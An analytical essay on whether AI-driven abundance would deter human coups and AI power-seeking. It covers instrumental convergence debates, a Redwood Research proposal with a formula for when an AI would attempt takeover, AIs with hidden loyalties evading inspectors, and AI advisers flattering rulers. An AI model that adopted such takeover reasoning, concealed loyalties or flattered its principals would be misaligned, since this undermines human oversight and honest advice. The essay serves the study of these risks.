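Suppose a man values a successful coup at 1, his current life at 0.99, and either a failed coup or destruction by a rival at 0. If he thinks there is a 40% chance that a rival will destroy him, he should attempt a coup with only a 60% chance of success. But if he expects a victorious rival to leave him with a life worth 0.9, he should wait unless his chance is above about 95%. His decision therefore depends more on how he expects the winner to treat him than on how rich he is.

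The danger is greater if the winner could keep power forever. Davidson and colleagues suggest that coup leaders could use AI to stay in power indefinitely. A politician who loses an election can usually run again a few years later, which makes losing easier to accept. If he thought the next election would be the last, he would have much more reason to cheat or use force.

The same is true if he cares mainly about rank. In the model of the mayoral contest, candidates spend in proportion to the value of the post. If the winner values each year in office equally, a forty-year term is worth ten times as much as a four-year term, so candidates spend ten times as much on a single contest.

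### Motives that plenty would not satisfy

Abundance would not satisfy someone who wants power for its own sake, and it might make him more willing to try to seize it. If he has more money than he can use, he loses little by spending most of it on a coup, though he still risks prison or death.

Many participants in the experiments were willing to pay for power that brought them nothing, but typically only small sums. Few people with so weak a desire for power would risk their lives for it, but they might not have to. Davidson and colleagues think the most plausible plotters start by seeking much more moderate power. For example, an executive might first insist that the company's best AI report only to him, then stop showing the board what it can do. Neither step would feel like a coup, and each would make the next one safer for him.

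Other people might seize power because they believe a catastrophe will happen if they don't, and more goods would not reassure them. According to SiliconANGLE, Sam Altman, who heads the AI company OpenAI, raised a related concern in August 2026. He warned that people frightened of AI escaping human control might be willing to give up a lot of liberty for safety, which could leave a few people in control of AI.

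Power could also become concentrated without anyone planning it. Companies might replace workers with AI because it is cheaper, until most government revenue comes from a few AI companies. The government would then depend less on its citizens, as the governments of oil states do. Even if abundance made people want power less, that would not prevent this outcome.

### If power comes before plenty

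The LessWrong argument applies to people who are already rich or expect to be, but someone could seize power long before goods become abundant. AI that can hack into an army's drones is software that a company can copy in a day, whereas houses, farms and power stations take years to build.

Suppose AI raises economic growth to 30% a year, more than ten times the usual rate in rich countries. The economy would still take over four years to triple and more than seventeen to grow a hundredfold. If AI became capable of helping with a coup at the start of this boom, plotters would have years to act while most people were still far from having all they wanted.

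*Extreme power concentration* illustrates this with an invented scenario. In 2029 an American company develops AI that can do AI research as well as human scientists. By 2032 a council of officials and executives controls hundreds of millions of AI workers and makes the most important decisions about military AI, while unemployment rises. By 2035 the American economy has tripled, but the executives are already powerful enough to take over the council and dictate terms to other countries. In this story, control becomes concentrated well before the country reaches abundance.

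The promise of abundance could still deter people from seizing power before abundance arrives. A general who is sure that he will be rich and safe in ten years has something to lose by joining a coup today. But in a period of rapid change, he may find it hard to trust that he will get his share. If he also expects laws and inspectors to make a coup impossible later, he has a reason to act soon.

### What the heads of AI companies propose

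Leaders of the top AI companies often promise abundance, but they don't assume that it will settle the question of control. According to Quartz, Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, says that "radical abundance" has to be distributed fairly, which he calls "more of a political question". The same article reports that Altman wants people to own a share of what AI creates because he thinks a simple cash payment would feel unsatisfying.

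In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei of Anthropic warned that AI could bring very fast growth and very high inequality, and that this might be hard to reverse. He suggested taxing AI companies or capital gains to fund basic incomes or capital accounts for everyone. He treated the danger of a "surprise seizure of power" separately. An automated drone army might obey unlawful orders that trained soldiers would be more likely to refuse, so he wants courts and legislatures, as well as commanders, to oversee such weapons.

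Mark Zuckerberg thinks the best protection is to give everyone superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human at nearly every intellectual task. In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* (2026), he imagines that only one person has a superintelligent lawyer and could win in court even when in the wrong. If everyone had such a lawyer, he argues, trials would be fairer than they are today.

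The example is convincing for lawyers, because a good lawyer on one side can answer a good lawyer on the other, but less so for weapons. If everyone could design a deadly virus, one person might release it before anyone else had a vaccine. Meta also plans to offer free versions of its AI and auction extra computing power. A person with the free version might not do well against an opponent who had bought a thousand times as much computing power.

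Altman presents a similar choice in principles he published in 2026. TechRadar quotes him as writing that power will be held either by a few companies that control superintelligence or "in a decentralized way by people". The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* (2026) notes that he offers the public access to AI, but does not present a range of competing providers as an alternative. People who only have access still depend on the company, which can change its AI or cut them off.

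Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) describes the dispute as one between competing theories of danger. Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, who heads the chip maker Nvidia, fear that a few gatekeepers will control AI, while Amodei fears that dangerous capabilities will spread faster than anyone can contain them. Both fears are reasonable, and measures to reduce one danger can increase the other.

We can learn little from these statements about what the men themselves want. Each proposal suits its author's business, and somebody who hoped to control superintelligence would have good reason to say that nobody should. Amodei at least acknowledged the problem in a television interview in November 2025. When the interviewer asked who had elected him and Altman to make such decisions, he answered, "No one. Honestly, no one" (Fortune, 2025).

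### AI systems that seek power

AI systems might also seek power for themselves. The standard argument is that they would seek it purely as a means, because a system can usually achieve whatever goal it has more fully if it has more resources and nobody can switch it off. Researchers call this instrumental convergence.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, states the idea mathematically. He defines power as the ability to bring about a wider range of outcomes, and asks whether a system with randomly chosen goals would tend to prefer more of it. He proves that it would in some situations. In others, we need to know something about the system's goals before we can rank its options by power in a way that predicts its choice. For example, power is mainly useful to an "easy to please" system, which finds most outcomes nearly perfect, for preventing a few disasters.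 To a system that finds most outcomes nearly worthless, power is useful for bringing about the rare good ones.

Tarsney thinks the argument is strongest when a system has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. Such power would tempt most systems, unless seeking it had major drawbacks or they could already expect a very good result without it.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that an agent can find something useful without being willing to do whatever it takes to get it. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. To show that AI is likely to cause a catastrophe, we would have to show that it will care too little about such things to refrain from disempowering humanity.

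Thorstad also criticises a well-known theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues. They show that most ways of reassigning a system's values among the possible outcomes would favour avoiding shutdown. Thorstad replies that most ways of reassigning his own values would have him harm an old lady instead of helping her across the street, because there are so many ways to harm her. That doesn't mean he was likely to turn out that way. Similarly, developers don't choose an AI's values at random.

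This is a good objection to the theorem, but Thorstad's reasons for optimism are weaker. For example, he asked the chatbot GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused. A chatbot's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of how a much more capable system would act given a real opportunity.

If AI systems seek power only as a means, giving them what they want might remove the incentive. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* proposes doing this whenever it is cheap. If an AI wants high scores on its tasks, developers could promise it nearly the highest score as long as they don't catch it undermining their control. It should then attempt a takeover only when:

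chance of success > share of its wants that developers promise to satisfy × its trust in the promise

With 99% satisfaction and 90% trust, the AI's chance of success would have to exceed 89%. This calculation is almost the same as the would-be dictator's and has similar weaknesses. A vastly superior AI might be almost certain to succeed. Some goals also have no limit. An AI that wanted to make as many paperclips as possible, a standard example among philosophers, would always have a use for more metal.

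The proposal could even backfire. If 90% of an AI's unwanted motives take few resources to satisfy and the other 10% are ambitions for long-term power, then once developers satisfy the first group, the ambitions will have more influence over what the AI does. An AI's motives may also be hard to identify. When a Redwood Research author tried the procedure on a Claude model, the model generally denied having preferences of its own. Abundance would therefore remove the incentive to seize power for systems that have modest goals and trust their developers, but not for systems with unlimited goals.

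### Safeguards and their weaknesses

If people seek power to get goods, the natural safeguard is to guarantee everyone a share of what AI produces. A basic income or an ownership stake would give people less to gain from a coup, and a legal guarantee made early might reassure those who fear being left with nothing. But the guarantee works only if the government keeps honoring it. A participant in the LessWrong discussion doubted that anyone powerful enough to pay a basic income would still want to pay it once they no longer needed workers and soldiers. The people most likely to attempt a coup are also already rich, so a guaranteed income would hardly affect them.

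If people seek power mainly out of fear and rivalry, rivals need to know that nobody is about to strike and that the losers will be safe. Companies and governments could let one another's inspectors see what their AI can do and how they are using their computers. Davidson and colleagues argue that even the most powerful leaders have good reason to support such protections while they don't know who will come out ahead. Such an agreement would become harder to maintain if one company or government took a clear lead. Inspectors might also miss an AI's secret loyalties, especially if their own AI was less capable than the one they were inspecting.

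If some people want power for itself, it is safer to make sure nobody can get too much of it. Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers train AI to refuse to help with coups and adopt security measures that even senior executives can't bypass. They also want armies to buy AI from several suppliers and to prevent any one person from commanding enough of it to take over. These checks work whatever a person's motive is, even if it is one nobody has thought of.

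The main weakness of such safeguards is that powerful people may remove them. In *Introducing Intelligence Age*, the opening post of an OpenAI blog, Ball (2026) quotes James Madison asking whether "parchment barriers" are enough to restrain people who seek power. Davidson and colleagues accept that a strong leader could remove many of their safeguards, though not those that depend on someone else, such as contract terms that a supplier builds into the AI. They add that leaders might never think of seizing power unless they saw a clear opportunity.

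Another approach is to prevent dangerous people from gaining power. In *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (2020), David Althaus and Tobias Baumann proposed developing hard-to-fake tests for traits such as psychopathy and sadism, and using them to screen candidates for powerful positions.

Even a good test would wrongly flag many people. Suppose 10 of 1,000 candidates are malevolent, and the test flags 90% of them but also 5% of the others. It would flag 9 malevolent people and about 50 others, so only about 15% of those flagged would be malevolent. It would also miss people who came to enjoy cruelty after they took the job, as Baumeister thought some perpetrators do. A government could misuse the test to bar its opponents from office, and a leader who already controlled the AI could refuse to take it.

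## How a ruler with secure power and unlimited goods would treat others

If every safeguard failed, one person might control an obedient superintelligence, with no rivals left to fear and all the goods he could use. In 2026 Seth Herd and a writer who goes by cousin_it debated how such a ruler would treat everyone else. They exchanged private drafts about ten times in a month, each strengthening his case in response to the other's, and then published the results. Both would prefer that nobody built superintelligence, or that it followed human morality instead of one person's orders. They still disagreed about how bad a single ruler would be if neither happened.

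### Why security might make a ruler kinder

Herd blames most of the suffering under past rulers on greed, fear and ignorance. His example of ignorance is a Soviet party chief who promised Nikita Khrushchev to triple his region's meat production. The chief slaughtered so many animals that production collapsed in later years, and he killed himself in disgrace. A ruler with a superintelligence would have no need to take anyone's goods and nobody to fear, and the superintelligence could tell him that a plan like the party chief's was absurd.

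Herd also claims that secure power "probably purifies" a person. He thinks circumstances shape character more than we usually assume, and that the circumstances of past rulers were terrible. A king who lost his throne could be killed along with his family. In a 2011 study of 1,513 European monarchs who reigned between 600 and 1800, the criminologist Manuel Eisner reported that about 15% were murdered. Nobody has ever been as safe as the ruler Herd imagines, so he thinks history offers little evidence of how that ruler would behave.

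Herd thinks the ruler's values on the first day matter less than what he comes to think over decades or centuries. The ruler would hear critics call him a tyrant and a buffoon, and would probably ask his AI whether they had a point. He could tell it to soften its answers, but unlike people who deceive themselves without noticing, he would remember giving the order. Herd adds that most people would rather be a great hero than a great villain if both were equally easy. He puts the chance of a good or very good outcome at 90 to 99% and the chance of a horrible one at 1 to 10%, but says he is very uncertain because hardly anyone has studied the question.

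A ruler who wants nothing from people would plausibly stop exploiting them, but it is less clear why he would go on to become a better person. One reader of the debate objected that people usually improve because something has gone wrong in their lives, and that a three-year-old who got whatever he asked for would be unlikely to grow into the best version of himself. The ruler might also ask his AI for some other change to his mind first, and never come to want to be good. Herd expects that most people, after enough reflection, would end up wanting everyone to be free and happy, but he gives little evidence for this beyond his view of human nature.

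### Why people might become disposable

Cousin_it thinks rulers treat people worse as the gap in power grows, and cites Leopold, who treated the Congolese worse than the Belgians. A ruler with AI would not need anyone's labour, so Cousin_it also cites the early United States, which had little use for Native Americans' labour and drove them off their land.

Herd replies that settlers wanted the land, so this was greed again. His ruler could find land elsewhere. The galaxy has about 400 billion stars, so he would lose almost nothing by leaving one to the people who already live around it. Cousin_it accepts that a ruler this rich could easily spare something for his favourite creatures. But he asks why those creatures would be us, when the ruler could design new ones, or keep a few of us and discard the rest.

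*It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, an essay on inequality after superintelligence, includes a milder version of this. A few rich people colonise the galaxy and fill it with their descendants, or with people engineered to their own specifications. After a few thousand years, the people left on Earth are a tiny fraction of humanity. They may live quite well, and the newcomers probably do too. Becoming a small minority is very different from being killed, and we can't tell from cousin_it's argument which is more likely.

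A ruler who means well could also do harm. Cousin_it imagines one who puts gay people through conversion therapy, or who tries to create a new kind of citizen as the Soviet Union did. Neither greed nor fear explains such acts. If the ruler believes, because of his religion or ideology, that he is helping, he may not see them as mistakes that his AI should correct.

The two men also disagree about whether the AI would tell the ruler the truth. Cousin_it says rulers have always wanted yes-men and would refuse an adviser that second-guessed them. He points to the American government's demand that Anthropic's AI place no restrictions on the government. An AI that flatters a ruler could let him lose touch with reality and gradually come to see other people as less important or less real. Herd answers that an AI clever enough to invent weapons must be good at telling truth from fiction, so it would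 flatter the ruler only if he asked.

However, an AI can know the truth without volunteering it. If a ruler tries two versions of an AI adviser and keeps the one he enjoys talking to, he is selecting for flattery without asking for it. Herd concedes in a footnote that leaders tend to surround themselves with flatterers, and that some would tell their AI to flatter them too.

### What 1% of a huge economy would buy

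Generosity would cost Herd's ruler very little. Suppose output grows 1,000-fold and he gives away 1% of it:

what others receive = 1,000 × 1% = 10 times today's total output

Today's world output comes to nearly $14,000 a year per person. Ten times that output, shared equally among the same population, would be almost $140,000 each. If a ruler had 1,000 times today's output and gave away only a tenth of 1% of it, others would receive as much as the whole world now produces.

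Governments already give something to people who can do little for them in return. In 2024 rich countries spent about a third of 1% of their national income on foreign aid. A ruler who gave at that rate would still hand out more than three times today's output. But aid also brings donors influence and trade, which he wouldn't need, so he might give less.

How much he gives depends on how much he cares. Suppose that doubling everyone else's income pleases him w times as much as doubling his own, and that each further doubling pleases him equally. He is then happiest when:

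share given away = w ÷ (1 + w)

If w is 0.01, he gives away about 1% however rich he is, which is why Herd thinks the ruler only has to be slightly more kind than cruel. But if w is zero, he gives nothing, and growth makes no difference to anyone else. If w is negative, he prefers others to have less, and growth gives him more resources to bring that about. If he spent 1% of his output on hurting people, that would be ten times what the world now produces.

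Cousin_it doubts that people care about others as much as Herd supposes, because rich countries have so much homelessness that they could easily prevent. Herd replies that he would agree about today's economy, where leaders take most of the wealth and leave little for others, but he expects growth to make even the part they leave enormous.

The calculation also assumes that nothing else has a stronger claim on the ruler's wealth. If several rulers compete, they have to pay for weapons first:

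what others receive = 1,000 × (1 − share spent on rivalry) × share given away

If rivalry takes 70% of output, roughly the share Germany spent on war in 1943, a gift of 1% of the remainder is still three times today's output. If rivalry takes 90%, the gift equals today's output, and at 99% the gift is a tenth of today's output. Cousin_it thinks competition can use up any amount of wealth, because whoever stops spending is conquered by someone who kept spending. Herd thinks this phase would be short, because nobody can keep building weapons forever without using them.

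Herd is probably right that such a contest would end eventually, but it might leave the wrong person in charge. A ruler who spent 1% on other people would have had slightly less to fight with than a rival who spent nothing on them. The winner would then have all the wealth in Herd's calculation and a w of about zero.

Rivals can also compete without weapons. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* describes a possible future in which rich people each rule a different planet and attract subjects by offering them better conditions. This competition would help ordinary people, as long as the rulers wanted subjects and let them leave.

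### Whether power makes people less kind

Psychologists have tested parts of Herd's claim about security on a much smaller scale. In four studies reported in *When the Boss Feels Inadequate* (2009), Nathanael Fast and Serena Chen found that powerful people became more aggressive when they felt incompetent in the area they controlled. This was true whether people had power at work, remembered having it, or got it from the experimenters. The aggression disappeared when the researchers boosted people's sense of their own worth.

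These results support Herd in that power alone did not make people aggressive. But the threat that made powerful people aggressive was to their self-esteem, and a ruler who is safe from every army may still suspect that he is bad at ruling. He will have good reason to suspect this if his AI does everything better than he does.

Fast, Halevy and Galinsky (2012), in *The destructive nature of power without status*, studied people who had control over someone but were not respected. They told 213 students that each would work in an imaginary consulting firm with a partner they would never meet. Some students got the admired job of producing ideas. Others got menial work, such as checking for typos, and read that students looked down on it. Each student then chose tasks that the partner had to do to enter a draw for $50. Some tasks were mild, such as clapping 50 times, and five were more demeaning,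 such as barking like a dog or saying "I am filthy". The researchers varied how much power students had by telling some of them that the partner could retaliate by removing them from the draw.

Students with power but no respect chose an average of 1.12 of the five demeaning tasks. Those with both power and respect chose 0.67, which was not clearly different from the number chosen by students whose partner could retaliate. The gap between the two groups with power is less than half a task, and if respect made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 3% of the time. One of the supposedly demeaning tasks was counting backwards from 500 in sevens, so this experiment alone is not enough to support a theory of how tyrants behave.

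If the finding is right, it is a reason to worry about a usurper who takes over a country with an army of robots, because he would have complete control over people who never chose him and may despise him. Another reader of the debate made a similar point to Herd, that many people who are already physically safe still worry about what others think of them. Herd agreed that this was a concern, but replied that the simplest way for a ruler to win people's good opinion is to give them what they want.

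An AI that kept telling a ruler how capable he was might make him less aggressive but also more reckless. *Power and Overconfident Decision-Making* reports that feeling powerful made people overconfident in their decisions, except when experimenters made them feel incompetent in the area they controlled.

Jon Maner and Nicole Mead came closest to testing the effect of security itself, in experiments they published in 2010. They put people in charge of a group and told some they could lose the position. Leaders who liked dominating others hid useful information from the group to protect their place, but only if the position was insecure. This fits Herd's argument well. But the same leaders also behaved better when their group competed against another, and a ruler of the whole world would have no outside rival to unite him with his subjects.

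Other experiments found that more power made people treat others worse. In 2015 Samuel Bendahan and colleagues let leaders divide money between themselves and their followers. Leaders with more followers and more freedom to choose were more likely to enrich themselves in ways that left the group poorer overall. People who scored high on honesty took less at first, but power affected them too. Herd could reply that these leaders wanted money, which his ruler would already have.

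In a 2017 review of this research, the psychologist Ana Guinote concluded that power mainly makes people pursue their own goals more energetically. In a well-known 2001 study, Serena Chen and colleagues found that people who generally feel responsible for others became more considerate when in charge, while people who expect a return for every favour became more selfish. On this view, power brings out what is already in a person. This is less hopeful than Herd's theory, in which a mostly good ruler gets better, and it makes the choice of ruler more important.

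### How much of this evidence holds up

Some of the most famous findings about power have failed to replicate. In 2006 Adam Galinsky and colleagues reported that thinking about having power made people worse at seeing things from another person's point of view. Charles Ebersole and colleagues repeated one of their experiments at about twenty universities and reported in 2016 that they had found practically no effect. Fast and colleagues compare their results to the Stanford Prison Experiment of 1971, in which students playing guards humiliated students playing prisoners. But Thibault Le Texier went through the experiment's archives and showed in 2019 that the organisers had coached the guards, so it is weak evidence of what power does to people by itself.

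There is better evidence that having plenty makes kindness easier. James Andreoni and colleagues put envelopes containing money through the wrong letterboxes in a Dutch city to see who would return them. Rich households returned more than poor ones, but after adjusting for the financial pressures on poor households, the researchers found no difference in how much the two groups cared about other people. The rich returned more because they were under less financial pressure, which supports Herd's calculation about the 1% but not his idea that comfort improves character.

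None of the people in the laboratory experiments had close to absolute power. They were in charge of strangers they might never meet, for less than an hour, while an experimenter set the rules and could stop the session. This could make the results misleading in either direction. People may behave better than usual because someone is watching, or worse because they assume nobody will really get hurt. Herd's claim is also about centuries of safety, which is longer than any experiment could last.

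A ruler would also have to feel safe, and being safe doesn't guarantee that. Stalin kept looking for enemies after most of his rivals were dead. A ruler whose power depended on an AI he could not understand might worry that it was secretly loyal to someone else or had plans of its own. He could ask it, but a disloyal AI would also say it was loyal. If he began to suspect the engineers who built it, he would have the same reason to kill them that past rulers had to kill people they suspected of disloyalty.

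### How a cruel person could get the job

Herd thinks sadists make up less than 1% of humanity, but accepts that harsh people are more common among the powerful. Herd's upper estimate, that 10% of rulers would be sadists, already allows for strong selection. For sadists to make up 10% of rulers but less than 1% of humanity, they would have to be at least eleven times as likely as other people to gain power.

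The selection seems to be much weaker in ordinary workplaces. A 2019 meta-analysis by Karen Landay and colleagues found a correlation of only about 0.07 between psychopathic traits and becoming a leader. In 2020 Cameron Anderson and colleagues reported that people who had tested as selfish and combative at university, roughly 14 years earlier, had gained no more power than others. They were better at intimidating people, but their bad relationships with colleagues cancelled out the advantage.

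This is reassuring about office managers, but less so about someone who seizes power with obedient AI. Disagreeable people were held back because they needed their colleagues, and he would need very few. He would also have to be willing to overthrow a government, which most decent people are not. Herd expects good people to overcome their scruples once a trustworthy AI tells them that somebody worse will take over if they don't. Some might, but an ambitious man would accept the same advice more easily.

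The danger of a bad ruler also returns each time power changes hands. If each new ruler has a 5% chance of being horrible, the chance that at least one of the first fourteen is horrible is:

1 − 0.95¹⁴ ≈ 51%

Fourteen reigns of thirty years each would last 420 years. Herd avoids this problem by assuming that the first ruler stays for as long as he likes, perhaps with medicine that prevents ageing. But then a horrible ruler would stay too. Within weeks of Stalin's death in 1953, his successors announced an amnesty that freed about 1.2 million prisoners, which they could not have done while he was alive.

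### When one person decides everything

A rare trait does little damage if other people can overrule those who have it. Suppose a council of nine makes decisions by majority vote, and each member has a 5% chance of being a sadist. If their characters are unrelated, the chance that sadists hold a majority is about 1 in 30,000. With a single ruler, the chance of rule by a sadist is 1 in 20. Herd also thinks a small group would be safer than one person, as long as its members controlled the AI together and could not gain by fighting one another. The calculation understates the risk if members choose their own colleagues, because a cruel founder may pick people like himself.

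Herd calls someone basically good if he wishes other people more good than harm overall. This may be too low a standard for a ruler with unlimited goods. Someone might be fond of nearly everyone but hate a particular ethnic group or the people who once humiliated him. Ordinary rulers sometimes have to choose between helping their friends and punishing their enemies because they lack the resources to do both. A ruler with unlimited goods could make eight billion people rich and torment a million others forever. He would still meet Herd's standard, because his goodwill would far outweigh his ill will in total, but that would not help the million. Herd doubts that people could hold a grudge for centuries, but this is untested because nobody has lived that long.

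Whether a small risk is acceptable also depends on how bad the worst case is. Suppose a good future is worth 1, human extinction is worth 0, and a horrible ruler is worth −k. If p is the chance of a horrible ruler and all other rulers are good, a single ruler is better than extinction only when:

k < (1 − p) ÷ p

If the risk of a horrible ruler is 1%, the gamble is worth taking only if that ruler would be less than 99 times as bad as a good future is good. At a 10% risk, the limit falls to 9 times. A ruler who enjoyed suffering could use technology to keep his victims alive, so people who think suffering can be far worse than happiness is good may reject the gamble even if they accept Herd's figures. Herd also writes that a sadistic ruler could be worse than everyone dying.

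### Whether spreading AI around would be safer

Herd accepts these risks because he thinks the main alternative, in which everyone has an AI that can invent weapons and build still better AI, is more dangerous. The most vicious people would have it too. He compares such an AI to a gun that can turn into a nuclear bomb. An attacker would need only one new weapon that defenders couldn't counter. Preventing such attacks would take surveillance so thorough that whoever ran it would have nearly absolute power anyway.

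Cousin_it thinks the world's defences would improve along with its weapons. If someone made a virus in a basement, another person's AI could find a cure, and police drones could shoot down an assassin's drone. A government with better AI could more easily detect larger weapons. Ordinary people could then use their own, weaker AI for self-reliance and small-scale resistance to the powerful.

The nine-member council helps explain the disagreement. If its members have to agree before anything happens, one sadist can do little. But if each has an AI that can destroy the world alone, one sadist is enough to destroy it, and the chance that at least one of the nine is a sadist is about 37%. Adding people reduces the danger when they have to agree and increases it when each can act alone. Cousin_it is right only if an individual's AI could never do that much damage. He expects this to be true, but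 admits that someone could invent a weapon with no defence.

Herd's historical evidence is about shared control. He says that famines killed many millions in British India and stopped with independence. The economist Amartya Sen explained this by arguing that elections and a free press force a government to act before people starve. Indians gained shared control of one government rather than an army each. Herd also says that a small group in charge of an AI would be much better if the public directed it through a democratic process. The two men may therefore agree more about sharing control of a powerful AI than about giving everyone a copy.

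### Comfort without a say

Even if Herd's ruler is generous, his subjects could have plenty of everything but no influence over how they are governed. Herd doesn't think this would make their lives much worse, since people in democracies have little say in practice and know it. One vote almost never decides an election, but voters together can remove a government. The ruler's subjects could not remove him by voting, striking or rebelling.

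The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a slave with a kind master is still not free, because the master could change his mind. People who don't share this idea of freedom still have a practical reason to want a say in how they are ruled. The ruler may not notice that one of his policies is making people miserable, and he may punish anyone who tells him, as Mao did when he purged Peng Dehuai for criticizing the Great Leap Forward. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* quotes another writer's description of a rich but static future, in which people without capital can compete for rank within their own social circle but can't affect the wider world. Some people would be happy with that, but it would be hard on anyone who wanted to start a political movement or change a law.

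It might also be hard to tell whether the subjects were content. Herd judges a future by whether the people living in it approve of it, and whether thoughtful people today would. But a ruler could have his AI change people's minds until they admired him. Herd mentioned this possibility himself, in reply to a reader who worried that a ruler would want people to think well of him, and said it need not be very harmful. It would make the first half of Herd's test useless, because the subjects would approve of whatever the ruler did. The second half would still work, since most thoughtful people today would object to a government that altered its citizens' minds to win their approval, even if it fed them well.
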